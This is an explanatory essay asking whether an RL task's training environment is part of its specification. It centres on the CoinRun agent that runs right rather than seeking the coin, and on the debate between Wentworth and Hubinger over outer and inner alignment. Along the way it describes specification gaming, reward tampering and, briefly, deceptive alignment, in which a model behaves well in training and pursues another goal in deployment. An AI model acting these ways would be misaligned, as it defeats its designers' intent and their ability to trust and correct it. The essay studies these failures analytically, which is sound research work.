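# Is the Training Environment Part of an RL Task Specification? CoinRun and the Line Between Misspecification and Goal Misgeneralization

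## What a reinforcement-learning task contains, and what happened in CoinRun

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, acts in an environment and receives a numerical reward for its actions. A training algorithm adjusts the agent to increase its total reward. Engineers have used RL to train programs that play Go, win video games and control robot arms.

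CoinRun is a small video game that researchers at OpenAI wrote to test reinforcement-learning (RL) agents. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained an agent on it with a reward for reaching a coin, and the agent learned to run to the end of the level whether or not the coin was there. The case has become the standard example of goal misgeneralization, in which an agent learns a wrong goal under a correct reward. Some researchers object to the word "correct" because the people who set up an RL task choose the training environment as well as the reward, and in CoinRun the training levels always had the coin at the end.

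### The parts of a training run

Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017), in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, give the standard formal picture in a few lines. At each time step the agent observes the *state* of the environment, which in a game means where everything is at that moment, and picks an *action*. The rule that turns states into actions is the *policy*. In current practice the policy is a neural network, and its behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, written θ. The environment then moves to a new state according to its *transition rules* (press jump on a platform and the character rises), and the *reward function* r assigns a number to what has just happened. One play-through from start to finish is an episode. Training adjusts θ to raise the expected total

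$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^{\,t-1}\, r(s_t, a_t)\Big]$$

where s is the state, a is the action, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. In the CoinRun experiments γ is 0.999, so a coin that takes 500 steps to reach counts for about six-tenths of a coin within immediate reach.

The 𝔼 in the formula stands for an average over episodes, weighted by how often each occurs. Those frequencies depend on the policy, the transition rules and the probability of each starting state. In a game with many levels, the starting states come from a *level generator*, code that uses a random number to build a map, including its obstacles and coin. CoinRun's transition rules are deterministic, so all variation between episodes comes from the generator and the agent's choices. The levels the agent meets in training, with their frequencies, form the *training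 distribution*. The levels it meets afterwards form the *deployment distribution*, or in an experiment the *test distribution*.

The remaining part is the *training algorithm*. The CoinRun experiments use Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a common method. PPO runs the current policy for a batch of episodes, estimates which actions led to more reward than expected, and changes θ by a limited amount to make those actions more likely.

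Designers determine nearly all of this. They write the reward function, the transition rules and the level generator, and they choose what the agent can see, which actions it can take, the algorithm and the network architecture. The policy is produced by the algorithm rather than written by hand, so if the agent has an aim, that aim is encoded somewhere in the learned parameters θ.

### The CoinRun experiment

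*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) introduced CoinRun to measure overfitting, an agent's tendency to memorise its training levels and fail on new ones. The character starts at the far left and the coin lies at the far right, with obstacles in between. The coin is the only source of reward. An episode ends when the character takes the coin or dies, or after 1,000 time steps.

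A year later Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, put a revised CoinRun into Procgen, a suite of 16 games with computer-generated levels. The agent sees a 64-by-64-pixel image and chooses among 15 actions. Procgen's designers wanted as much variety as possible because they reasoned that an agent has to learn a policy that copes with everything the generator varies. For CoinRun, they list the number and types of platform sections, the location of the crates, and the location and types of the obstacles. The coin's position is not on the list, and by default it stays at the far right.

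Placing the coin at the right end of every level did not harm the benchmark for its own purpose. Training and test levels came from the same generator, so an agent that ran right for any reason would score as well as one that looked for the coin. The designers could have varied the coin's position, since the 2018 paper also describes a sister game, CoinRun-Platforms, in which several coins are scattered at random across the level.

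For training, Langosco and colleagues kept the default arrangement, with the coin at the right-hand end of each level next to a wall. Their reward function gave 10 for the coin and 0 for everything else, and the agent trained for 200 million time steps on 100,000 generated levels. For testing, they kept the same reward function but changed the generator to put the coin at a random place the character could reach.

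The agent mostly ran past the coin. It still jumped the chasms and dodged the enemies, and it continued to the end of the level, where there was now nothing to collect. It did this consistently across training runs with different random seeds. Rohin Shah and others at DeepMind got the same result with their own modified CoinRun for *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022). In such an episode, according to the paper's companion page, the agent goes to the end, time runs out, and the reward is zero.

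Langosco and colleagues worked out how often a policy that ignores the coin would still collect it by accident. Their agent missed the coin somewhat less often than such a policy would, so the coin's position seems to have had a small effect on the agent's path.

The agent might instead have learned to move right or to head for a tall wall that faces left, and in ordinary levels the two look alike. To tell them apart, the experimenters made the end wall permeable. In all 114 episodes in which the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept going right. PPO also trains a *critic*, a second output of the network that estimates how much reward is still to come. The critic's estimate was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, whether or not a coin was in view, and in the permeable-wall levels it typically peaked just before the agent passed through the wall. The agent's actions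 therefore fit "move right" while the critic's estimates fit "reach the wall", but "reach the right-hand end" is close enough for most purposes.

A goal of this kind is a *proxy goal*, meaning one that earns high reward in training but leads to different behaviour from the intended goal elsewhere. In CoinRun, the intended goal was to reach the coin and the proxy goal was to reach the right-hand end. Training contained no *distinguishing level*, meaning a level in which pursuing these two goals earns different rewards, so the rewards alone could not push the agent towards one goal rather than the other.

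Langosco and colleagues use *inductive bias* to explain why the agent learned to run right instead of seeking the coin. Inductive bias is the tendency of a model and its training algorithm to learn some solutions rather than others that fit the training equally well. They expect an agent to learn a proxy instead of the intended goal when the proxy relies on simpler features or can be achieved more often along the way. Running right plausibly relies on simpler features, since the network does not have to recognise a coin. This preference is not fixed, and the failure becomes much rarer when a small share of the training levels have randomly placed coins.

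### Misspecification and goal misgeneralization

Most authors use *misspecification* to mean a fault in what the designers reward. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) gives a typical definition, in which the training objective does not accurately capture what the designers intend, and pursuing it leads to harmful outcomes.

A clear case comes from the robot experiments of Popov and colleagues, in which a simulated arm had 7.5 seconds to pick up one Lego brick and stack it on another. Rewarding only the finished stack taught the arm nothing, because random movements almost never produce a stack. So the team added smaller rewards for steps along the way, including one for lifting the brick, and in one version they measured the lift from the wrong point on the brick. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), retelling the case in *Specification gaming*, identify that point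 as the underside of the red brick. The arm flipped the brick over, which raised its underside, and collected the reward without stacking anything.

Krakovna and colleagues call this specification gaming, which they define as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". The fault here is in the reward function, because flipping the brick earns reward wherever the two bricks start on the table, and will do so until somebody corrects the reward code.

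*Goal misgeneralization*, as usually defined, happens without any such fault. *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards* (Shah, Krakovna and colleagues, 2022) describes a system whose capabilities carry over to new situations but whose goal does not, so it competently pursues the wrong goal. CoinRun fits this description because the agent kept its skill at the game and used it to get to the wrong place.

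Goal misgeneralization is usually contrasted with capability misgeneralization, which *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) defines as a policy acting incompetently in new conditions. Langosco and colleagues show an example from CoinRun in the conference slides for their paper, where an agent fails after the contrast of the image it sees is changed. The two failures call for different remedies. If an agent plans with a learned model of its environment, a better model will probably make it more competent, but if the agent has the wrong goal, a better model also makes it more effective at reaching that goal.

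Langosco and colleagues tried to define exactly what it means for an agent to competently pursue the wrong goal. Their definition compares two probabilities for the path τ that an agent follows through a test level. The first, p_agt(τ), is the probability of τ under a policy that pursues some reward function, averaged over a set of candidate reward functions. The second, p_dev(τ), is the probability of τ under an arbitrary policy that nobody has optimised for anything. A policy undergoes goal misgeneralization if its test reward is low and p_agt(τ) is on average greater than p_dev(τ), so that it appears to be pursuing a goal other than the one being rewarded.

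The paper tested the definition on artificial paths through a small grid, and it sorted these simple cases correctly. It assigned a probability of 0.9999 of being goal-directed to a path that headed for the goal's former location, and 0.07 to one that wandered at random until it hit a memorised route. The paper acknowledges that the computation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments. For CoinRun, the judgement that the agent has a goal rests on watching it play and on tests like the permeable wall.

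Langosco and colleagues also distinguish the two kinds of failure more simply, by scoring the bad behaviour with the reward function from training. Flipping the brick scores well, while running past the coin to an empty wall scores zero.

Many authors connect this pair of failures with *outer* and *inner alignment*, terms defined in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), by Evan Hubinger and others. Outer alignment is the problem of making the training objective capture what the programmers intend. Inner alignment is the problem of getting the trained model to pursue that objective. Hubinger and his co-authors pose the inner alignment problem only for mesa-optimizers, which are trained models that themselves search for ways to achieve some objective. It arises because training selects a model by its score on the training data, not by its internal objective.

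Later writers have used both terms more loosely. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, for example, treats misspecification and outer alignment failure as the same thing. Langosco and colleagues say their experiments do not demonstrate mesa-optimization, so CoinRun is an inner alignment failure only in the looser sense that the trained model pursues something other than the training objective.

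Whether the CoinRun task was specified correctly depends on whether its specification includes the training environment. Under the definitions above, the task seems correctly specified. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* finds no fault in how the designers specified the goal, since taking the coin is always rewarded and nothing else is. But authors use "specification" in different senses, and sometimes one author uses it in two. In the post that retells the Lego story, Krakovna and colleagues say that the specification of an RL task includes the choice of training environment as well as the design of the reward. Two years later, Krakovna was also an author of the DeepMind post that presents goal misgeneralization as something that can happen under a correct specification. In CoinRun, the reward code was the same in training and testing, but the level generator was different.

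## The case for counting the training environment as part of the specification

In their 2020 post on specification gaming, Krakovna and colleagues adopted the broader definition, in which a task specification consists of the reward function and the training environment.

One example from Krakovna and colleagues depends on counting the training environment as part of the specification. A programmer wanted a simulated robot to learn to walk, but it learned to hook its legs together and slide along the ground. They call this task misspecified because of incorrect assumptions about the simulator's physics. They add that designers seldom make such assumptions explicitly, and more often nobody thought of the detail at all. An engineer who wanted a coin-collecting agent and trained it on the default CoinRun levels would be making a similar assumption, that the coin's fixed position does no harm.

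The comparison is imperfect. The robot slid during training and earned reward for it, whereas the CoinRun agent did nothing objectionable until the coin moved. Two years later, four of the post's nine authors (Krakovna, Jonathan Uesato, Ramana Kumar and Zac Kenton) helped write *Goal Misgeneralization*, which treats the specification in cases like CoinRun as correct. In that paper, the specification is a scoring function s, such as a reward function. But training selects a network by the value of s(f_θ, D_train), where f_θ is the network with parameters θ and D_train is its training data. That value depends on the data as well as on s, so if the specification is whatever training pushes the network to satisfy, it includes D_train.

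### Wentworth's argument

The alignment researcher John Wentworth turned this idea into an argument in *"Inner Alignment Failures" Which Are Actually Outer Alignment Failures* (2020). He does not use the word "specification", but he treats the objective as the reward together with the training distribution, so his argument also applies to the broader definition.

He starts from the policy that a perfect optimizer would find:

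$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}\Big[\sum_t r_t \,\Big|\, \pi\Big]$$

Here r_t is the reward at step t. The expectation is J(θ) from the standard formal picture, without the discount and with the training distribution made explicit. Training optimizes only this expectation, without access to the reward function's values in levels that are never sampled.

Suppose training produces a policy π that behaves badly in deployment. Its expected training reward either equals that of π\* or is lower, because π\* achieves the maximum.

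- If it is equal, π is one of the optimal policies. The objective gave its highest score to a policy that nobody wanted, so the objective was wrong.
- If it is lower, some other policy scored better and the training algorithm did not find it. The optimization failed.

Wentworth concludes that once the objective is right, only imperfect optimization can produce a bad policy. This conclusion depends on a strict standard, under which an objective is right only if every policy that performs well in training also performs well in deployment.

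CoinRun is the exception. Suppose a skilled player reaches the coin at step 100 of a training level. With a reward of 10 and a discount of 0.999, a policy that seeks the coin earns about 9.06. A policy that runs right with equal skill takes the same path and earns the same amount. This holds in every other training level, so if one of the two policies is optimal, both are. If the coin were instead on a ledge that the character can reach at step 40, the coin-seeker would earn about 9.62 and a right-runner that jumps past the ledge would earn nothing. "Go right" therefore belongs to the first case, and by Wentworth's standard the CoinRun objective was wrong even though its reward function rewarded only coins.

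Hardly any trained network reaches the exact maximum, so a literal reading would put nearly every failure in the second case. A more useful test is whether better optimization would have removed the bad behaviour. In CoinRun it would not have, because an agent that ran right flawlessly would already have the top score.

The argument also gives a precise account of what a few distinguishing levels would do. Let ε be the share of training levels in which the coin lies somewhere other than the end, and let Δ be the average reward that a right-runner loses in such a level. If the two policies are otherwise equally skilled, then

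$$J_{\text{train}}(\text{coin}) - J_{\text{train}}(\text{right}) = \varepsilon\,\Delta$$

When ε is zero, the two policies are tied. When ε is 0.01 and Δ is 9, the coin-seeker leads by 0.09, about one per cent of either policy's reward. Running right is then no longer optimal, so an agent that still did it would have failed to optimize. But an imperfect algorithm could easily miss so small a lead. As discussed under Wentworth's post, an optimizer of averages will accept worse performance on rare data in exchange for better performance on common data, so how often a level appears matters, as well as whether it appears.

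### Birth control and masturbation

Wentworth takes his examples from evolution, which he treats as an optimizer that selects organisms for reproductive fitness. The simplest is a virus that spreads quickly among the rodents of one Pacific island but poorly on the mainland. The virus has no goals. Evolution optimized it for fitness on the island, which is a different objective from fitness on the mainland.

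He then classifies differently two human behaviours that both seem to frustrate evolution's "aim". Wanting birth control did not lower anyone's fitness in the ancestral environment, because no pills existed there. Evolution would not have selected against a willingness to take them, however thoroughly it had optimized humans for that environment. He therefore classes birth control as an outer alignment failure, a mismatch between fitness then and fitness now.

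Masturbation was available in the ancestral environment. Wentworth supposes that it wasted some reproductive effort, but too little for evolution to correct quickly. A human fully optimized for ancestral conditions would probably not masturbate. He therefore calls it a true inner alignment failure, which persists because the optimization was incomplete.

One commenter suggests that masturbation may have discarded ageing sperm or brought health benefits, in which case it did not reduce fitness and the example fails. The distinction does not depend on this example, though, because the test is still whether more optimization in the same environment would have removed the behaviour. CoinRun belongs in the same category as birth control, because the agent's training included no coins in the middle of the level, just as the ancestral environment included no pill.

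Wentworth applies the same test to *deceptive alignment*, a hypothetical case in which a model recognises it is in training, behaves well until deployment, and then acts on a different goal. If the deceptive model earns the maximum training reward, he counts it as an outer alignment failure, because the objective scores a model with harmful plans as optimal. Many authors instead regard deceptive alignment as the central example of an inner alignment problem. Wentworth reserves inner alignment for models that exploit a weakness in the search itself. He compares these to a "greedy" gene, which raises its own chance of being passed on and so survives even though it makes the organism somewhat less fit.

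Wentworth later softened his claim about terminology after a long exchange with Evan Hubinger and others. Hubinger had replied that his own definition of outer alignment was about the reward function in the limit of unlimited data. In an update to the post, Wentworth accepted that his critics' definitions, which exclude generalization errors from outer alignment, divide the subject reasonably well. In those terms, his claim becomes that outer alignment, no generalization error and full optimization together guarantee an aligned system. The update weakens the post as support for calling CoinRun an outer alignment failure, but under either set of definitions, the CoinRun agent's policy did as well as the intended one on the only measure that training applied.

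### Why a reward function needs an environment

A second argument comes from reinforcement-learning theory, where a policy's average score, J(θ), depends on the environment as well as the reward function. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's standard textbook (2018), defines the environment as everything outside the agent, including the computation of reward. A single function, p(s′, r | s, a), gives the joint probability of the next state s′ and the reward r. Online study notes on the same material, also titled *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, conclude, "A complete specification of an environment defines a task".

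Usage in the field is less uniform than that sentence suggests. Sutton and Barto also say that the reward computation "defines the task facing the agent", which opponents of counting the environment can cite just as fairly. *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) defines a task as an environment paired with a specification *for* that environment, so the environment is part of the task but not part of the specification. *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (2026), a survey of RL environments, keeps the environment out of the task as well, and describes a task as a goal set in an environment that could support infinitely many others. These are choices of vocabulary, and they cannot settle where a designer's mistake lies. Under all of these definitions, a reward function ranks policies only after somebody supplies the environment.

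*Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL* (Littman, Topcu and colleagues, 2017) shows how much can depend on that. Its example is an agent that must reach a goal without ever entering a bad state, and that has two actions. The first always leads through a bad state for one step and then to the goal. The second leads safely to the goal unless the agent slips, with probability p, into a bad state where it stays forever. Because the first action always fails the task, the second is the right choice whenever p is below 1.

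The designer writes a reward of +1 for the goal and a penalty of r for each step in a bad state, with a discount of 0.8. A permanent stay in the bad state then costs r/(1 − 0.8), or 5r. Working out the two expected returns, the second action wins only if

$$r\,(1 - 5p) > 0.8\,p$$

If p is 0.1, any penalty above 0.16 produces the right behaviour. If p is 0.3, the bracket is negative and the agent prefers the first action however large the designer makes r, because a bigger penalty also makes being stuck worse. The desired behaviour and the form of the reward are the same in both cases, and only the probability of slipping in the environment differs.

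Littman and colleagues compare a reward function to a program, an environment to its input and a policy to its output. They want programs that work on every input and propose a logical language for writing tasks that way, so they regard the dependence on the environment as a defect to repair. Their example also differs importantly from CoinRun, where the coin reward does rank the coin-seeker above the right-runner when the coin moves. Their comparison still supports a more modest conclusion, that "this reward function is correct" is an incomplete claim until somebody names the range of environments it covers.

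Even in a fixed environment, the reward function may not fully specify the task. White (2016), in *Unifying Task Specification in Reinforcement Learning*, shows this with a taxi that must pick up a passenger in a small grid and deliver them elsewhere. Each step carries a penalty of 1, turns carry a slightly larger penalty, and a successful pickup or drop-off carries none. White varies only the discount. With a discount of 0.1 on the pickup and 0.99 everywhere else, the taxi takes an efficient route. If the discount is instead zero whenever the taxi is at the pickup point with the passenger aboard, the taxi drives out of that square and back indefinitely and never delivers the passenger, because each return cancels all later penalties.

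White defines a task as a set of allowed policies, a reward function, a discount and an *interest function*, which gives each state a number for how much the user cares about performance there. She specifies these "on top of" the environment's transition rules and says her purpose is to keep the objective separate from the dynamics, so her definition does not support including the whole environment in the specification. The interest function is still relevant to CoinRun, because a designer who wants the agent to get the coin wherever it is cares about levels where the coin has been moved. A training distribution that never includes those levels has the same effect as setting the interest function to zero for them.

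### The reward as evidence about what the designer wanted

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli et al., 2017) goes further and treats the training environment as part of what a reward function means. In its example, an engineer named Alice programs a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. Her training environment contains no lava, and she does not think to mention lava in the reward. A robot that takes the reward literally may drive through lava in a new environment. A reward that penalised lava would have produced the same behaviour in training, so the missing penalty is no evidence that Alice is indifferent to lava.

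They express this as a probability:

$$P(\tilde{w} \mid w^*, \tilde{M}) \propto \exp\Big(\beta\, \mathbb{E}\big[\,w^{*\top}\phi(\xi) \mid \xi \sim \pi(\xi \mid \tilde{w}, \tilde{M})\big]\Big)$$

The weights w̃ describe the reward that Alice wrote, and w\* the reward she intended. M̃ is the training environment, ξ is a path that the agent might follow in it, φ(ξ) counts the relevant features of the path, and β measures how good Alice is at designing rewards. Alice is likely to write a given reward to the extent that an agent following it *in the training environment* does well by the reward she intended. A robot can invert the formula to infer what she may have wanted, and that inference still depends on M̃.

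In CoinRun, an agent using this formula could not tell from the reward whether its designer wanted it to reach the coin or the right-hand end of the level. Either designer could have written "10 for the coin", and on the default levels either would have got what they wanted. One of the paper's test environments is close to this situation. Two sensors give the same readings throughout training but different readings on certain squares in the test. The literal agent relies on one sensor and heads for those squares, while the agent that treats the reward as evidence goes to a target that both sensors identify.

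This supports the broader definition only up to a point. Alice's reward function, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call misspecified, leaves something out, while the coin reward does not. Their work shows that designers check a reward against the environments they have in mind, which makes those environments relevant to interpreting it. That does not mean a reward that happens to be right everywhere becomes wrong because the designer checked it only in some places.

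### What designers can change

Engineers already treat the environment as something they design. In *Automatic Environment Shaping is the Next Frontier in RL*, Park, Margolis and Agrawal (2024) observe that most people who train robots in simulation leave the RL algorithm alone and adjust the environment until the robot does what they want. Park and colleagues call this *environment shaping*, and they count the reward as one of the things to shape, along with the observations, actions, starting states, goals and rules for ending an episode early.

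They also measured how much these choices matter by removing them one at a time from three standard robot tasks and testing the resulting policies in an environment without any shaping. A simulated humanoid scored 7,554 with every choice in place, 5,237 with a sparser reward, and 0 with unprocessed observations. A robot hand's score fell from 38,777 to 0 when it started every training episode from the same state. Training with a single goal lowered the score of a third robot, Anymal, from −45 to −2,516, but raised the hand's score to 141,155. These scores measure competence and don't show a robot skilfully pursuing the wrong goal, but they do show that many decisions besides the reward function determine what a robot learns.

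Park and colleagues describe the engineer's job as two nested optimizations:

$$\max_{f}\ J(\pi^*; \mathcal{E}^{\text{test}}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \pi^* \in \arg\max_{\pi} J(\pi; \mathcal{E}^{\text{shaped}})$$

The training algorithm searches for the policy π\* that does best in the shaped environment, and the engineer searches for the shaping f that makes π\* do well in the test environment. This procedure puts Wentworth's standard into practice. An engineer who found a CoinRun agent running past coins would reject the current f and try another. However, Park and colleagues reserve the term "task specification" for r, which stays fixed while the engineer changes everything else.

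In CoinRun, the case for looking at the levels rests on more than convenience, because no reward function that depends on states and actions could have made a perfect coin-seeker score higher than a perfect right-runner on the default levels. The two policies pass through the same states and take the same actions there, so they always receive the same total reward. That would still be true if the designers had given 1,000 points for the coin, penalised every jump or rewarded each step towards the coin. Such changes might have influenced which policy the algorithm reached first, but not which one scored higher. Moving the coin in some of the training levels could have given the coin-seeker the higher score, and the designers wrote the code that places the coin.

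The broader definition has practical appeal. If "the specification was correct" means only that the reward function was correct, an engineer may conclude that the design work is finished and the remaining problem lies in the learning algorithm. Counting the levels as part of the specification makes them one of the things to check before training.

Training on more varied levels fixes the failure in CoinRun, but *Goal Misgeneralization* describes why that fix is hard to rely on elsewhere. Designers would have to anticipate every relevant kind of variety before deployment, and many features of the world stay fixed throughout any training run. The paper's hypothetical example is an assistant trained before the COVID-19 pandemic to arrange someone's social life. It learns to book restaurants because its user always met friends there. Few designers in 2019 would have thought to include a pandemic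 in the training data. The broader definition treats that omission as a flaw in the specification, and critics object that by this standard every failure in deployment would count as misspecification.

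## The case for limiting the specification to the reward function

Researchers who limit the specification to the reward function accept that the default CoinRun levels led the agent to learn the wrong goal. They want a separate name for that kind of failure because a faulty reward and a narrow set of levels need different fixes. Langosco and colleagues adopted the term "goal misgeneralization", which Rohin Shah had proposed, partly to stop readers from confusing the failure with reward misspecification. An earlier version of their CoinRun paper had called it "objective robustness failure".

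### Scoring the behaviour with the training reward

In a footnote to their paper, Langosco and colleagues give a test that scores the bad behaviour with the reward function from training. If the behaviour scores highly, as flipping the Lego brick did, the reward function is at fault. If it scores poorly, as running past the coin did, the reward function already gives it less reward than the intended behaviour, and the agent must be pursuing something else.

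*Goal Misgeneralization* describes a case with an even larger gap between the scores. An agent in a three-dimensional world has to visit coloured spheres in an order that changes with every episode. It gets a reward for each correct sphere and a penalty for each wrong one. In training, a partner bot often visited the spheres in the right order, and the agent learned to follow it. When the experimenters substituted a bot that visited them in the wrong order, the agent followed that one too and did far worse than a random policy. The agent could observe its past rewards, so it had evidence of its mistake. The reward function penalised every wrong sphere, so it is hard to see what a designer could correct in it.

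A low score alone does not show that an agent has the wrong goal, since an incompetent agent also scores badly. When the experimenters turned the same agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. *Goal Misgeneralization* therefore adds a condition that Langosco and colleagues do not have: the agent must be capable of the intended task in the new situation. The paper provisionally defines "capable" as meaning that the agent could learn to do the task well there much faster than a system starting from scratch.

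The scores can also be close. In another of Langosco and colleagues' games, the agent uses keys to open chests and earns a reward for each chest. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, and the test mazes had twice as many keys as chests. In the test mazes, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. If it still opens every chest, it loses reward only through discounting, because the detour delays some of the rewards. Occasionally it left chests unopened and spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys shown in its on-screen inventory, which lowers its score more. The footnote sets no threshold for a poor score, so a detour to collect extra keys is at most a mild case of goal misgeneralization.

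The alignment researcher Richard Ngo built a fuller classification on the same test in *Outer vs inner misalignment* (2022). He considers a policy that earns high reward in training and is then placed in a different environment without further training. If it behaves incompetently, its capabilities have failed to generalize. If it behaves competently and well, it is aligned. If it behaves competently but badly, the failure is reward misspecification when the behavior scores high on the original reward function and goal misgeneralization when it scores low.

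Ngo requires the behaviour to be undesirable as well as low-scoring, since otherwise a policy could count as misaligned while doing what people want. He also sets aside *reward tampering*, in which an agent interferes with the mechanism that computes its reward. A tampering agent can receive a high reward for behaviour that the untampered function would score very low, so whether the behaviour counts as low-scoring depends on which reward is used.

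### Comparing the reward with what the designers want

The scoring test applies only after something has gone wrong. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) had made a similar distinction between kinds of task, which applies before any failure occurs. Each of its small grid games has two functions. The agent receives the reward function R. The performance function R\*, which the agent never sees, measures how well it does by the designers' real standard, including safety. A game poses a *specification problem* if R and R\* differ, and a *robustness problem* if they are identical.

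One of the specification problems is a boat race. The agent is supposed to sail clockwise around a track, and it gets 3 points whenever it enters an arrow tile in the clockwise direction. It can earn as much by moving back and forth on a single arrow tile as by sailing laps, but R\* measures net clockwise progress, and moving back and forth makes none.

In the lava world, one of the robustness problems, an agent learns to cross a bridge over a lake of lava and is then tested with the bridge one cell higher or lower. R and R\* are the same in both versions, so an agent that repeats its old route into the lava scores badly on both R and R\*. CoinRun is also a robustness problem by this standard, because its reward of 10 for the coin matches what the designers wanted both before and after the coin moved.

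This division shows where a better learning algorithm could help. Leike and colleagues trained two standard deep RL algorithms on the games and expected both to fail the specification problems, because neither was designed to account for anything beyond R. In the lava world, an agent that maximized R in the test would be doing what its designers wanted. They suggest two policies that could achieve this, one that senses the lava as it moves and one that keeps as far from the lava as it can. Getting better at maximizing R would not solve the boat race, where an agent can maximize R without making progress.

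*Goal Misgeneralization* brings the agent's own behaviour into the comparison. Following an earlier scheme by Pedro Ortega and others, it distinguishes three objectives:

- The *ideal objective* is what the designers have in mind. In CoinRun, this is to collect the coin.
- The *design objective* is their attempt to formalize it, which the paper equates with the scoring function. In CoinRun, this is 10 for the coin and 0 for everything else.
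- The *revealed objective* is the one that best describes what the agent does. In the CoinRun test levels, this is to reach the right-hand end.

Specification gaming, or outer misalignment, is a gap between the ideal and design objectives. Goal misgeneralization, or inner misalignment, is a gap between the design and revealed objectives, and it is the only one of the two found in CoinRun.

This scheme leaves out the training levels. The paper describes the design objective as the one "actually used to build the AI system", and the designers also used the levels to build the CoinRun agent, so a defender of the broader definition could fairly include them in the blueprint. The scheme excludes them by identifying the blueprint with the scoring function, which makes the reward-only definition clear but gives no reason for it. Under this scheme, the revealed objective also depends on which levels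 one observes. On the default levels, "collect the coin" describes the agent's behavior as well as "reach the end" does, and the two descriptions differ only when the coin is moved.

### Hubinger's definition

Evan Hubinger defines a correct reward function more generally. In the comments on Wentworth's post, he calls an objective function outer aligned if every model that is optimal under it, given perfect optimization and unlimited data, is aligned. His *Clarifying inner alignment terminology* (2020), published during the same discussion, sets out a full scheme of terms in which outer alignment is one of several problems whose solutions would together make a system safe. Failures that come from limited training data fall under other headings.

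Both conditions are meant to rule out causes of failure other than the reward. Perfect optimization rules out a weak algorithm, and unlimited data rules out a narrow set of levels. An agent with unlimited CoinRun data has seen coins in every position, and the best policy for that data goes to the coin, so the coin reward is outer aligned. In the boat race, moving back and forth on one tile earns as much reward as sailing laps even with unlimited data, so at least one optimal policy is bad and the reward is not outer aligned.

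Wentworth objected that "unlimited data" does not say which data. Even an infinite data set contains situations in some proportion. If a share λ comes from the training distribution and the rest from deployment, the optimal policy maximizes

$$\lambda\, J_{\text{train}}(\pi) + (1-\lambda)\, J_{\text{deploy}}(\pi)$$

and a λ of 0.25 may favour a different policy from a λ of 0.98. The amount of data from each source can even grow without limit while the share from deployment shrinks towards zero. The optimal policy in the limit is then whatever is optimal on the training distribution, and Hubinger's definition gives the same verdict as Wentworth's.

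In CoinRun the proportions would hardly matter. An agent that can see the coin in time can do its best whether or not the coin has been moved, so any share of levels with a moved coin, however small, makes running right suboptimal. Hubinger made a similar point about supervised learning, where a model learns from labelled examples. He argued that a perfect model has to be right on every example, however rare. Wentworth replied with the example of medical scans, where two patients can produce the same image although only one of them has cancer, so no model that sees only the image can be right about both. Suppose 60 per cent of the patients behind a certain image have cancer in the training data, but only 40 per cent do in the hospital that uses the model. The best answer for that image is then "cancer" in training and "no cancer" in the hospital. Wentworth added that the problem does not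 depend on exact duplicates, because real models treat many slightly different images as the same.

For reinforcement learning, Hubinger answered by fixing the environment. The policy has to be optimal in the environment that the model will actually encounter. A reward function r is then outer aligned for a deployment environment M if every policy in

$$\arg\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{M}\Big[\sum_t r_t \,\Big|\, \pi\Big]$$

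is aligned. Wentworth's formula differs from this one only in taking the average over the training distribution. Both men therefore need an environment before they can judge a reward function, and the reward-only definition turns out to exclude only the *training* environment.

The choice of M also answers a possible complaint about CoinRun, because the coin reward passes wherever the coins are in deployment. If every deployment level has its coin at the end, running right is still an optimal policy, but it does no harm because it always gets the coin. If some coins have moved, running right is no longer optimal.

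Wentworth also objected that Hubinger's assumptions remove everything that makes generalization a problem in practice. Hubinger replied that this was deliberate, because he wanted a definition of outer alignment that leaves generalization out. Wentworth answered that a definition should separate generalization failures from other failures, and that Hubinger's works only where generalization failures never arise. Hubinger seems right on this narrower question. The agent with unlimited data is a hypothetical for judging the reward function, and it is useful for that even if nobody could ever train such an agent.

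The definition does require anyone who calls a reward function correct to say what M includes. A post titled *on the confusion between inner and outer misalignment* discusses a question-answering system that might kidnap people to improve its answers. If the system is generally intelligent, it could carry out a kidnapping, so a reward function that doesn't rule this out looks incomplete. If the system is narrow, nobody expects the reward function to mention kidnapping, and avoiding it seems to be a job for training. The post recommends deciding beforehand which problems the reward function should address and which training should address.

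### The maze with red exits

A commenter on Wentworth's post gives the clearest practical reason for keeping the reward function separate. In the commenter's example, the task is to reach the exit of a two-dimensional maze. In the training mazes, every exit is red and nothing else is, but some exits elsewhere are other colours. One designer rewards the agent for reaching red things, and another rewards it for reaching exits.

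| What the agent reaches | "Reward red things" | "Reward exits" | Present in training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A red exit | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| A blue exit | 0 | 1 | No |
| A red object that is not an exit | 1 | 0 | No |

Either designer may end up with an agent that heads for red things and ignores blue exits. The commenter calls this an outer alignment failure if the designer rewarded red things, because that reward is wrong for mazes with blue exits, and an inner alignment failure if the designer rewarded exits.

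The two designers need different fixes. The one who rewarded exits can add mazes with blue exits, and the existing reward will favour agents that leave by them. If the other designer adds the same mazes, the agent earns nothing for reaching a blue exit, and if there is a red object in a corner, it earns a point for going there. More varied mazes would then strengthen the habit the designer wants to remove. That designer has to change the reward, and will probably need the new mazes too, because the original and corrected rewards give the same numbers on the old ones.

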